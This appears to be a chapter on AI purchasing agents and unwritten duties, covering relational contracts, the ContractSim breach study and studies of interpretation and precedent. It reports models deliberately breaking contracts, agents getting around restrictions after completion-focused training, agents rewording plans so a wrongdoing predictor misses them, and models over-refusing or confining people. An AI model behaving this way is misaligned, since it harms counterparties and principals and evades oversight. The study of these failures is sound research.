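The distinction between important and silly rules helps with some of these conflicts. Suppose a foreign supplier expects an elaborate greeting and a personal gift, and the company forbids gifts to suppliers. The agent can give the greeting with little effort. It should refuse the gift, because the company's rule guards against bribery, and breaking it could harm people outside the deal.

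### The site that forbids automated purchases

Like a chieftain's announcement, the site's terms of use may or may not be rules that people enforce. Under the Normative Modules architecture, the purchasing agent would take "order 200 chairs here" as its candidate action and ask who would criticise it. The site's owner might cancel the order or close the company's account. Other shoppers might object if automated buyers regularly empty the shelves.

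The agent could then look for evidence of enforcement, but some of that evidence is easy to misread.

| What the agent finds | What it suggests about the ban |
|---|---|
| The site turns away agents that identify themselves | The owner enforces it |
| The site has a separate ordering system for agents | The ban probably covers only the ordinary checkout |
| Shoppers complain about automated buyers | Other people support it |
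| Agents posing as human shoppers receive their orders | Almost nothing, because the owner doesn't know |

The last row shows why low predicted criticism isn't enough to justify the purchase. An agent that hid that it was an agent would rarely be criticized, so a module that considered only criticism would recommend buying wherever the site was bad at detecting agents. The ban also differs from a chieftain's order about fruit because it is the owner's decision about how others may use the owner's site, and weak enforcement alone doesn't cancel that decision.

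The agent also should not dismiss the ban as a silly rule just because the company intends to pay. Shops often exclude automated buyers to stop resellers from taking all the stock, and an order for 200 chairs could also leave none for other customers. Unless the site offers a way for agents to order, the purchasing agent should not buy there. It can ask the seller for permission, or send the manager the offer so that a person can decide whether to order.

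## What makes an agent honour a term nobody wrote down

An agent may correctly predict that people will object to something and do it anyway. People who recognise an unwritten duty usually keep it, mainly because breaking it could mean paying damages, losing business, harming their reputation or feeling guilty. These deterrents work under different conditions, as the example of the mover and the vase shows.

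| What deters her from breaking the vase | Who has to find out | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | A court, which must also accept that the term existed | The vase is worth less than a lawsuit |
| Lost business | The principal | She is leaving the job tomorrow anyway |
| Reputation | Other employers | Nobody asks for references |
| Guilt | Nobody else | She sees nothing wrong in breaking it |

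Damages are least reliable for unwritten terms, because the injured party must prove both the term and the breach. Businesses therefore honour many unwritten terms to protect future deals.

### The value of future business

In economics, a relational contract is an informal agreement that rests on the value of future dealings. Even very long written contracts may depend on one. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, cite the 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers, which had important gaps that informal agreements covered. Since no outsider enforces these agreements, they can depend on things only the parties see, or that would cost too much to describe in advance. But they must be self-enforcing, meaning each party must prefer keeping the agreement to breaking it.

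Let *G* be a party's one-time gain from breach, and *S* the surplus, which is what the relationship is worth to that party in each period beyond its next-best option. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the party puts on the next period. If the other side ends the relationship after a breach, the party gains *G* now and loses

δS + δ²S + δ³S + … = δ/(1 − δ) × S

The agreement therefore holds only if

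G ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × S

Suppose a supplier can save $50 by skimping on something its customer never put in writing, and the relationship is worth $10 a month to the supplier.

| δ | Value of the future relationship | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $40 | No |
| 0.833 | $50 | Just |
| 0.9 | $90 | Yes |

The weight δ reflects both impatience and the chance that the relationship will continue. A supplier that values a dollar next month at 98 cents, and sees a 92% chance of another order, has a δ of about 0.9. If the customer announces that this order is the last, δ drops to zero and the supplier has no commercial reason to pass up even a small gain.

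Baker and colleagues derive a version of the condition that covers both sides, since a buyer may also be tempted to withhold a promised bonus. The sum of the two temptations must not exceed 1/r times the joint surplus over the parties' best fallback, where r is the interest rate. (This is the same multiplier as δ/(1 − δ) when δ = 1/(1 + r).) Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, points out that the limit also restricts how much pay the parties can credibly promise each other.

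A good fallback makes the relationship less valuable. Baker and colleagues show that even a mediocre open market can prevent a better relational contract, since a party that breaks its word can trade there instead. AI agents may have this effect if they make new trading partners easy to find. If quick search improves the supplier's other options until the relationship is worth only $4 a month, then at a δ of 0.9 future trade is worth $36 and the supplier will skimp. Easier search would help buyers get a better price but make sellers less willing to keep unwritten promises.

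Ownership also affects the temptation to break a promise. Suppose a buyer has promised $90 for goods that are worth $100 to the buyer and $60 to anyone else. If the buyer already owns the goods, breaking the promise saves the full $90. If the supplier still owns them, a buyer who breaks the promise has to negotiate for them, and in the model the two settle on the midpoint of $80, so the buyer saves only $10. Assigning residual control rights can therefore make an unwritten promise easier to keep, as well as settle who decides when there is no promise.

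The formula assumes that the other side always discovers a breach. If the chance of discovery is *d*, a party that breaches risks only *d* times the value of the future relationship. At a δ of 0.9, the supplier in the example would skimp if it had less than a 56% chance of being caught. This seriously weakens the incentive to honour unwritten duties. For example, a company that never sees the cheaper offer its agent passed over has no reason to stop using the agent.

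### Whose future is at stake

A purchasing agent receives none of the surplus. It loses no income when a customer leaves, and a new copy may begin the next order with no memory of the last one. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, has a discount factor that works mathematically like δ. But that factor usually applies only within a training episode, such as a single purchase, so later events carry no weight.

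Somebody else must therefore have a future to lose, and who that is depends on the duty.

| Who bears the loss | What they can lose | What must happen for this to restrain the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The company that uses the agent | The goodwill of its suppliers | The agent counts later orders, though its instruction mentions only this one |
| The provider | Subscriptions | Customers discover the breach, and the provider changes the agent |
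| The model's developer | Sales to providers | Reports of the breach reach the developer, which retrains the model |

The company's future is the natural substitute when the agent deals with a supplier. The company may expect to order furniture for years and have a δ of 0.95. But if it tells the agent only to minimise the cost of this order, the agent will act as if δ were zero. The company will save a little on the chairs but lose out later, when the supplier stops doing it favours.

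A duty to the company itself depends more on the provider. Suppose the provider that earns a hidden $2,000 rebate on the order for 200 chairs also makes $300 a month from the company's subscription. At a monthly δ of 0.95, the subscription's future value is 19 × $300, or $5,700, and the prospect of losing it is enough to deter the provider if the company is certain to find out. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected loss is only $1,140, so the rebate is worth taking. The provider could also lose other customers if the rebate became public, but hidden rebates are profitable because customers rarely learn of them.

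Halac observes that parties to a relational contract often don't know how valuable the relationship is to the other side. A seller dealing with an AI agent may not even know whether the agent's principal plans to buy again. If the seller assumes the principal won't, it has less reason to do anything the written order doesn't require.

The formula therefore describes the incentives of the firms around the agent better than the agent's own. Those firms can restrain the agent only through its training, its instructions and the systems it works with. Liability rules could increase the firms' potential losses, but somebody would still have to change the agent's behaviour in response.

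### Rewards for the work that can be measured

Training can also work against an unwritten duty. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured work draw effort away from the rest. An employer may therefore do better with weak rewards, or even a fixed wage, even when it can measure part of the job well and the worker responds readily to incentives.

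Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Suppose the value of the lessons equals the hours spent on test practice times the hours spent on creative problem-solving, so pupils need some of each. On a fixed salary, the teacher works ten hours and splits them evenly, producing a value of 25. With a bonus for test scores, the teacher works 14 hours and spends 13 of them on test practice. Scores rise, but the value falls to 13 despite the longer hours.

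Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the result to AI systems, where what sounds like one task is often several. An agent told to get coffee, for example, must also avoid hurting anybody in the break room. A self-driving car's designers can easily reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but they can hardly measure whether it accommodates other drivers. Improving each part of the task separately could make overall performance worse, so the designers may have to reward speed less than they could, to let a weaker and less reliable signal about cooperation still influence the car.

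An AI agent trained to complete tasks has no working day to divide and no dislike of effort, so the analogy needs some adjustment, but completing a task can still conflict with an unmeasured duty. Suppose a grader gives an agent 1 for a finished task and 0 for an unfinished one. On some tasks, the only way to finish is to get around a restriction, which works 60% of the time. Trying to get around it earns 0.6 on average and stopping earns nothing, so training teaches the agent to try. Training with the same grader also teaches it not to ask questions if nobody is there to answer.

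A developer could give a reward of 0.7 for a justified stop. That would reverse the agent's choice, but only if the grader can tell a justified stop from an unnecessary one. Otherwise the agent will also learn to give up on legitimate tasks it has a 65% chance of finishing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result suggests reducing the reward for completion relative to other signals, such as a reviewer's judgement of whether the agent should have stopped, though the agent would then probably finish fewer tasks.

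Anthropic has reported that Claude models worked around restrictions when they couldn't complete a task. These reports are consistent with the explanation that rewards for completion caused the behaviour, but they don't establish it. To test it directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, reward only one of them for justified stops, and compare how both behave under a restriction that wasn't in their training.

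### A penalty inside the agent

Guilt deters people even when nobody else finds out, and this makes it the most attractive of the four motives to copy. The internal penalty for predicted wrongdoing that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose would play the same part in an AI agent. In its simplest form, the agent would choose the action with the highest value of

V − λ × p

where V is the value of the action to the principal, *p* is the predicted probability that people would condemn it, and λ is the size of the penalty. Even an accurate estimate of *p* has no effect on the agent's choices unless λ is large enough.

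The $1.40 chairs show how hard it is to set λ. Buying 200 of them saves the company $27,720. If λ is $10,000 and the agent puts the probability of condemnation at 90%, the penalty is $9,000 and the agent buys them. It would refuse only if λ were above $30,800. But a fixed λ that high would also add more than $300 to the cost of any purchase with a 1% chance of a complaint, so the agent would turn down ordinary bargains. λ therefore has to rise with the seriousness of the wrong, which means the agent must predict how strongly people would object as well as whether they would.

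A bigger weakness is that the agent can profit from the predictor's errors. Suppose the predictor recognises 99% of wrongful plans, and the agent considers 1,000 wrongful plans to find the best one. About ten will escape the penalty. If any of those is more profitable than the honest alternatives, the agent will choose it, without intending to deceive anyone. A predictor that is very accurate on typical behaviour may therefore give poor protection against an agent that searches widely.

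The agent may also influence what the predictor sees. The same act could be described as "fill in the form with sample text" or "send the police a false witness statement", and only the first sounds harmless. An agent that learns to describe its plans the first way will receive a smaller penalty for the same conduct. People do this too, as when a mechanic paid per repair persuades himself that a customer needs new brakes. But the mechanic's customers and colleagues can still object, and an internal penalty needs a similar outside check.

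Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't discuss how an agent might exploit the prediction. As a precaution, developers could keep the predictor separate from the agent and show it the actual request the agent is about to send, along with the request's likely effects. They could also make the agent ask a person when the predictor is uncertain. Adding a second predictor would help less if both were language models, because Arbel and Hoffman found that different models tend to make the same mistakes.

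### The ContractSim supplier game

The catering negotiations described earlier come from ContractSim, a test by Sajja and colleagues that also covers whether language models keep their contracts. A customer with $200 buys pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer over 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers dishes in even-numbered weeks. In the most uncertain settings, ingredient prices vary, the caterer may receive as little as half of an ingredient order it paid for in full, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil between deliveries. Only the caterer sees these events.

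The game has no courts or refunds, and the two sides cannot communicate after they agree. The last move is a payment, made after the final delivery, so a customer who cares only about this game has nothing to lose by withholding it.

To judge the models, Sajja and colleagues computed how three idealised parties would carry out a contract.

| Baseline | What it does |
|---|---|
| Rational complier | Earns as much as it can while keeping to the contract with a probability of at least 95% |
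| Rational exploiter | Takes advantage of a party that always complies, by paying or delivering nothing |
| Rational conditional complier | Keeps to the contract until the other side breaks it, then stops |

They assessed negotiation separately. One baseline assumed that both sides revealed everything they knew and found the best possible contracts, which set an upper limit. Another used a simple concession strategy: keeping information private, opening with an ambitious demand and lowering it as the deadline approached.

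Without uncertainty, the models' contracts came close to the upper limit. In the four settings with little or no uncertainty, all nine pairings of Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol reached contracts that were mutually beneficial on average. In the two most uncertain settings, only three pairings did so when the customer placed a low value on the food and the caterer had little money, and seven did when both amounts were higher. Across all settings, 15.1% of the contracts left a party worse off than no deal. Private information alone can't explain the failures, because the concession rule found mutually beneficial contracts even in the most uncertain settings.

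### Who broke the contract

To test performance, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts themselves, so that a model's poor negotiating would not affect how well it could perform. Each of the three models played all 180 as both customer and caterer against each computed baseline, for a total of 3,240 games. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first when it faced a conditional complier, which would have kept its side. Payoffs are in dollars, and the last row shows the conditional complier's results when it took the model's place.

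| Player | Broke first as customer | Payoff as customer | Broke first as caterer | Profit as caterer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 347 | 41.7% | 54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 356 | 16.1% | 41 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90.0% | 366 | 28.9% | 55 |
| Conditional complier | 0% | 344 | 2.8% | 49 |

The models therefore broke between 16% and 90% of contracts with a cooperative partner. GPT-5.6-Sol typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the food. It earned about $22, or 6%, more than the conditional complier. In one game, a Claude caterer deliberately stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs.

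The difficulty of the contracts doesn't explain this. In the uncertain settings, the models broke contracts about as often when an ideal caterer could fulfil them 95% of the time as when one could do so 55% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, read the players' recorded reasoning and classified, on average across models, 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' as deliberate. Most of Gemini's breaches as a caterer were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients. These percentages are rough because the classifier made a single pass and had no usable reasoning for 63 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 162 breaches as a customer.

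The models defended themselves fairly well against a party that broke the contract immediately. They stopped performing in at least 89.5% of the games where the other side broke it first, though some reacted slowly. As a caterer, Claude lost an average of $19.60 before it stopped working for a customer who never paid.

Sajja and colleagues repeated one of the most uncertain catering settings as a contract for hotel cleaning and as one for AI computing services, with the same structure but sums 100 and 1,000 times larger. Claude's overall rate of breaking first rose from 32% in catering to 57% in AI services, though they describe the models' behaviour as broadly consistent across the three versions. Multiplying every sum by the same number shouldn't change a rational player's choice, so the wording or the size of the numbers seems to have affected Claude's.

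### The effect of one added sentence

The models' instructions help explain these results. Each prompt made the player's own payoff its priority, and none required the player to keep the contract. With no court to enforce the contract and no future business to lose, withholding the final payment was the best way to follow that instruction. But the prompts were also incomplete. A human buyer whose boss asked her to save as much money as possible would normally assume that she still had to pay for the food.

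Sajja and colleagues then tried filling the gap with added instructions. In one, they told the models to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that they wouldn't be forced to. In another, they told the models that the game was repeated and that they might lose future contracts with the same party if they breached. With this guidance, the models broke only 2.8% to 13.1% of contracts.

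Keeping the contracts cost money. When the models received both instructions, customers' payoffs fell towards the conditional complier's, which suggests that much of their earlier advantage had come from breaking contracts. Gemini stayed ahead as a customer, but only because it still broke some contracts. Caterers earned well below the baseline, perhaps because they could keep a difficult contract only by spending more than the computed strategy did, for example on spare ingredients.

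The prompt described a repeated game, but no second contract followed. The result shows that models respond to a description of future business, but not whether they weigh that future as the formula requires. An experiment could test this by telling the model the odds of another contract. If breaking the contract gains $50 and each contract yields a surplus of $10, a model that weighs the future should break the contract when the chance of another is 70% and keep it when the chance is 90%. A model that kept it in both cases would be following something more like a norm, and would be more dependable on the last order.

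### Plans that others can read

ContractSim's theoretical appendix describes how compliance can be profitable even when the two sides won't do business again. Suppose a catering contract is worth $10 each to the customer and the caterer, but the customer can get $60 by breaking it, which leaves the caterer with a loss. If the caterer can foresee what the customer plans to do, it will refuse a customer who plans to break the contract, and that customer will earn nothing. A customer who plans to comply will get the contract and earn $10. Planning to comply is therefore better, as long as the customer sticks to the plan when they could take the $60. Decision theorists call sticking to a plan in this way resolute choice.

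Sajja and colleagues prove that the argument also works for a party that complies only as long as the other does, which protects it from exploitation. They suggest that AI agents might predict each other's plans from past conduct or by simulating each other. Simulation could give them an advantage over human traders, who can't run copies of each other.

The argument fails for small breaches, however. If the breach would still leave the caterer with $3, the caterer is better off accepting the contract even when it expects the breach. The customer then has no reason to plan to comply fully.

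The prompt experiment also raises a practical problem. Adding one sentence to the prompt greatly reduced how often the models breached, so a caterer that simulated the right model with the wrong prompt could badly misjudge its customer. The caterer would need reliable evidence of the customer's private instructions, which may also contain the highest price the customer will pay.

### From written terms to unwritten duties

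ContractSim's results concern terms that both sides could read. Its prompts required every contract to state the prices, the quantities in each delivery and the payment for each payment week, so a customer that withheld the last payment broke an express term. Sajja and colleagues required this detail so that they could attribute failures to the models and not to vague contracts.

The breach also benefited the model's own side. If an AI agent ignores its unwritten duties to its principal, including the loyalty that agency law demands of a human agent, the principal suffers. The models broke written terms that nothing enforced, but they did so in pursuit of the goal they had been given, so they would not necessarily treat unwritten terms worse. The same devotion to that goal might lead them to protect their principal's other interests, or to sacrifice any interest that the goal leaves out.

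A small change to the game could help decide between these possibilities. The customer's instructions could mention that its company has a second order with the same caterer, but that order wouldn't count towards the customer's payoff. If the customer could get cheaper pizza by giving up the second order, its choice would show whether it protects an interest that nobody told it to protect.

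## Keeping interpretation consistent through canons and precedent

An agent may be willing to honour an unwritten term but interpret it differently from one day to the next. Suppose two offices of the same company each tell a copy of the purchasing agent to buy 200 chairs. One copy refuses chairs sold "as is", and the other buys them. Either choice might be defensible, but managers can't learn the agent's default or plan around it if it changes from order to order. Inconsistency also lets people get the answer they want by rephrasing a request until the agent agrees.

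Courts face the same problem, because many judges apply the same words to different facts.

### How courts keep their answers alike

Canons of interpretation are general rules for reading a text. One is that a list excludes anything it doesn't mention, so if the company's policy requires approval for "desks, lamps and cabinets", chairs don't need approval. Contract law has its own canons, such as reading an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it.

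Under the doctrine of precedent, a court decides a case as earlier courts decided similar ones, even if the judge would have preferred another result. The judge can depart from an earlier decision by *distinguishing* it, or showing that the facts differ in a way that matters. If two lower courts read a term differently, a higher court can settle its meaning for both on appeal. A legislature or government agency can rewrite a text that keeps causing problems. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide anyone.

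He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI developers now govern their models with written principles but have built almost none of the mechanisms, such as canons and precedent, that keep legal interpretation consistent. In one of their examples, GPT-4 operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. The model hears that the city is in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple asks to go to the lobby. It shuts the doors and still refuses to let them out after 16 simulated hours, with one passenger crying. The model notices that confinement might also count as harm, but the law gives it no way to compare the two harms, and nobody can appeal its decision.

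### Precise rules and broad standards

A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule makes sense for situations that come up often. Suppose a company spends $400 of staff time writing a precise rule about warranties. Applying the rule costs $1 per purchase, while applying the standard "get reasonable protection against defects" costs $5. The rule pays for itself after 400/(5 − 1), or 100, purchases.

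Precise rules also lead to predictable mistakes, such as paying for a guarantee on the $120 chairs when they already carried an implied warranty. A standard avoids that mistake if whoever applies it has good judgement.

A language model can apply a standard for a fraction of a cent, which on Kaplow's reasoning favours standards, but the low cost doesn't make the results predictable. According to He et al., vague language is sometimes a sensible choice because it leaves room for unforeseen circumstances. But they think its value depends on institutions that guard against misreading, and that vague principles are therefore riskier for AI, which lacks such institutions, than for courts.

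### Fifty-six rules and five judges

To measure how much models disagree about written principles, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. In Constitutional AI, the training method behind that document, a model picks whichever of two answers better follows a randomly drawn principle, and its picks help train the final model. If models read a principle differently, then which model does the picking affects what the final model learns.

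The judges in the study by He and colleagues were five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They read real conversations between people and ChatGPT and judged, yes or no, whether ChatGPT's response complied with a rule. They applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations, then the five most disputed rules to 5,000.

Their measure of disagreement was entropy. If a share *p* of the judges answers yes, the entropy of the verdict is

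−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

When all five judges agree, *p* is 1 or 0 and the entropy is zero. With a 3–2 split, the two terms are 0.6 × 0.737 and 0.4 × 1.322, which add up to 0.97.

| Split among five judges | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 0.97 |

On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most about a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They split on it in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81, which implies a 3–2 split about half the time. They split in 21% of conversations even on the right to freedom of thought and religion, one of the least disputed rules.

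The rule on equality probably did so badly because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. One judge may decide that a soup recipe breaks the rule because it doesn't recognise anybody's rights, while another may consider the omission harmless, so their disagreement is about a gap in the rule.

### Twelve ways to read a rule

He and colleagues then tried to reduce the disagreement by telling all five judges how to interpret the rules. They wrote 12 strategies based on *Reading Law*, by the American judge Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner. "Narrow" corresponds to textualism, the theory that judges should follow the words alone, and "Broad" to purposivism, the theory that they should consider what the words were meant to achieve. The last column shows the average results for the five most disputed rules.

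| Strategy | Instruction to the judge | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.67 |
| Narrow | Apply the words as written, without guessing at their purpose | 0.58 |
| Broad | Serve the rule's purpose, even against its literal text | 0.59 |
| Ordinary meaning | Use everyday meanings unless the context is technical | 0.58 |
| Omitted case | Treat whatever the text doesn't cover as outside the rule | 0.60 |
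| General terms | Apply general words broadly | 0.61 |
| Negative implication | Treat a list as complete | 0.55 |
| Grammar | Follow the structure of the sentence | 0.59 |
| Whole text | Read the rule as one coherent whole | 0.57 |
| Consistent usage | Give a repeated word the same meaning each time | 0.58 |
| Surplus meaning | Give every word some effect | 0.52 |
| Harmonisation | Read the parts so that they don't conflict | 0.57 |
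| Specific over general | Let a specific instruction override a general one | 0.60 |

Every strategy reduced disagreement on average, but none came close to removing it. The effect depended on the rule. Treating lists as complete cut the entropy for the equality rule from 0.81 to 0.55 but did not change it for a rule about showing caution. On a rule about preferring human control, the judges disagreed slightly more with the broad and omitted-case strategies than with no strategy.

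The canons themselves probably don't account for all of the improvement. "Consistent usage" helped about as much as most of the others, even though one-sentence rules seldom repeat a word. The prompts with a strategy also included a sentence warning the judges that many rules contain ambiguities they must resolve. Some of the improvement may come from that sentence, which the prompt without a strategy lacked. A control prompt with the same warning and no canon would test this.

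A strategy can also create disagreement in cases where the judges had agreed. He and colleagues compared the average fall in entropy where the judges had disagreed with the average rise where they had agreed. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the rise was larger under every strategy except surplus meaning. Overall disagreement still fell, because the judges had initially agreed on so few conversations.

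### Rewriting the rule

Instead of controlling the reader, a developer can revise the text, as an agency revises an unclear regulation. He and colleagues automated this with one judge model that applied each rule under all 12 strategies, giving 12 verdicts per conversation. They chose the five rules on which those verdicts differed most, and repeated the following steps:

1. Show a smaller model the rule and three conversations on which the 12 readings were almost evenly split.
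2. Have it propose ten new wordings.
3. Apply each wording under all 12 strategies to a set of difficult conversations.
4. Keep the wording with the lowest average entropy, and stop when a round improves it by less than 0.01, or after ten rounds.

In a second version, they trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning. Agreement among the readings made up 80% of its reward, and similarity to the original wording made up the rest. The table shows revisions from this version, tested on 5,000 conversations not used in training.

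| The response must originally | The response must now | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
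| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

One dissent among the 12 readings of every conversation would produce an entropy of 0.413. An entropy of 0.033 would correspond to such a dissent in only about one conversation in 12. Rewriting the rules therefore worked far better than the canons, but the two experiments used different rules and measured different things. He and colleagues measured whether one model gave consistent readings under 12 strategies, so five different models might still interpret the revised rules differently.

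The first three revisions improved the rules by replacing a duty to do something with a duty not to do something. The soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so it was unclear whether it complied with the old rule, but it plainly doesn't promote torture either. The new rule is clearer and requires less. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings thought these revisions mostly kept the original meaning, though they were less sure about torture than about the risks to humanity.

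### Agreement and correctness

The first version of the loop had no reward for staying close to the original rule. When it was used to clarify the last rule, "minimize long-term risks for humanity", it produced a requirement that every response include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". This rule would be useless even though judges would interpret it consistently, since any judge can tell whether a response contains a song.

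Entropy measures only agreement. Five judges who always answer yes get the best possible score, zero, and so do five purchasing agents that all buy the $1.40 chairs. Even agreement among different models is limited evidence that an interpretation is correct, because the models make some of the same errors.

Disagreement is more informative, because if a question has one right answer and the judges split 3–2, at least two of them are wrong. On the equality rule, the splits imply that the average judge was right at most about 70% of the time, even if the majority was always correct. Entropy therefore gives a maximum for accuracy but no minimum. Finding the minimum requires comparing the verdicts with an outside answer, as Arbel and Hoffman did when they scored models against the clauses they had hidden.

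A consistent mistake has some advantages over a random one, because people can learn to expect it and one correction fixes every case. For some questions, it hardly matters which answer people use as long as they share it. For example, a supplier and a buyer need the same understanding of whether "by Friday" includes Friday evening. Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important to settle the law than to settle it right. That seems true of delivery times, but it is a poor argument for letting an agent consistently cancel other departments' orders.

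### Precedent as a way to define a principle

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, proposes defining principles through decided cases rather than rewriting them. Any new wording will also be unclear somewhere. A model told to be "fair" has to work out what that means from its training data. A set of decisions about what was fair in particular situations would give the word a meaning that people can inspect beforehand.

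Caputo draws on three legal theorists who disagreed about what a judge should do when the written law doesn't settle a case. Their views are easier to compare on a concrete question, such as whether a ban on "automated purchases" in a shop's terms applies when an AI agent finds the chairs and fills in the order form but the manager clicks "buy".

| Theorist | What decides an unclear case | How a judge might approach the ban |
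|---|---|---|
| H. L. A. Hart | The judge's choice, in light of social aims | The words clearly cover a program that buys alone at midnight. This case lies at their edge, so weigh the shop's interests against the customer's |
| Ronald Dworkin | The principle that fits past decisions and shows them in their best moral light | Ask which principle justifies letting shops exclude machines at all, then apply it here |
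| Cass Sunstein | Analogy with decided cases, using only modest principles | Ask whether this is more like a browser filling in an address, or a reseller's program emptying the shelves |

Hart thought such edges unavoidable, because lawmakers can't foresee all the facts and don't yet know what they will want when new ones arise. Dworkin argued that the community's principles still bind judges in these cases, so they aren't free to choose. Sunstein doubted that people with different values would ever agree on those principles. They can often agree on the result in a particular case, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on anything deeper. He called this an incompletely theorized agreement. One person may accept the manager's purchase because she believes in free markets, while another may accept it because no other shopper loses anything.

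Caputo sees Constitutional AI as close to Dworkin's approach because it starts from broad principles. The counterpart to Sunstein's approach is a University of Washington project that collects cases for AI models to follow. Its researchers took real requests for legal advice and asked experts which facts, such as the user's age, would change the right response. A language model then varied those facts to create new cases, and members of the public judged possible responses to them.

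Principles alone are too vague to predict what a model will do, and cases alone don't show which of their facts mattered. Sunstein admitted that any two cases are alike in countless ways, and he later accepted that analogy needs some theory of which similarities count. Caputo would therefore combine principles and cases. People would choose principles, a model would generate difficult cases under each, and people would decide those cases and give reasons. Their decisions would become fixed points for deciding later cases. If people who started from different principles reached the same result, the developer would have an incompletely theorized agreement to build on. A few higher principles, including protection for minorities, would govern conflicts among the rest.

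The proposal is attractive because it relies on questions people can answer. Few managers could define "reasonable protection against defects", but most could say whether they would have bought a particular chair. But Caputo offers no experiment and wrote most of the essay in 2024, when nobody had yet trained a model on the Washington cases. Whether precedent works this way depends on how models use the cases they are given.

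### What models do with past cases

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to reason about dangerous requests before answering. They compared training data based on long, detailed safety rules with data based on a short instruction and example cases. The models complied with 1.8% and 2.9% of harmful requests after training on the rule-based data, and both complied with 0.3% after training on the data with cases.

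Long rules also tended to make models refuse harmless requests, such as an employer's question about how to "eliminate" jobs. Case-based training did this too, but less strongly. When Jin and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning with the same kind of cases, the models answered slightly more harmless requests than before any training, 89.1% (up from 88.0%) for one model and 91.2% (up from 88.8%) for the other.

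These results fit Caputo's proposal, but the case-based training included examples and also had far fewer rules, so the improvement may come partly from brevity. The models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, examined more closely how models use precedent. They gave models a written policy, a customer's request and three past cases, each with its facts and recorded decision. In one example, the games shop Steam guarantees a refund if the customer asks within 14 days of purchase and has played for under two hours, and it reviews other requests individually. A customer had owned a game for nine days and played for three hours when an update removed a feature the shop had advertised.

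When shown no past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved this refund in one of six attempts. When shown three similar cases labeled as denied, it never approved the refund. When the researchers changed only those three labels to "approve", it approved the refund every time.

That is not necessarily a mistake. One of the three past customers had owned the game for 200 days and played it for 120 hours. If the shop really had refunded that customer, a lawyer would say the new customer had an even stronger claim. The model followed precedent correctly, and the problem was in the record.

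The facts of the past cases had a stranger effect. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved 65 borderline requests under policies the researchers paraphrased from nine real companies and agencies. Without past cases, it approved 55%.

| Decision recorded in the past cases | Past cases that merited approval | Past cases that merited denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
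| Denied | 6% | 29% |

In every row, seeing deserving past cases made the model less likely to approve the new request. Perhaps three hours of play looked excessive because the three past customers had all played for less than two. A lawyer would distinguish those cases, because a guarantee for short play doesn't imply a refusal for longer play. The effect was about as large on requests that human reviewers thought the company should approve as on those they thought it should deny, so it was not a correction of earlier leniency.

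The two effects partly cancel out. With correctly recorded past cases, the model approved 44% of requests after seeing approvals and 29% after seeing denials, a difference of only 15 percentage points. Yao and colleagues also found that switching the recorded decisions changed the approval rate by 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 points when they were variations on someone else's request. The misleading effect of the facts was almost as large with these variations as with the near-copies.

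This is a problem for an agent that relies on a company's old orders, because near-copies are rare in practice. The agent would often get little guidance from past decisions, yet irrelevant details would still sway it. Sunstein's problem of choosing the right likenesses therefore matters in practice. Yao and colleagues cite more favourable evidence from a 2025 study by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, who found that past decisions guided new ones better than general rules did in most of the communities they examined. The past cases in the refund experiment included no reasons. Recording the reason for each decision might help, since a note such as "approved because the advertised feature disappeared" would show the next reader which fact mattered.

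### Room for the judge's preferences

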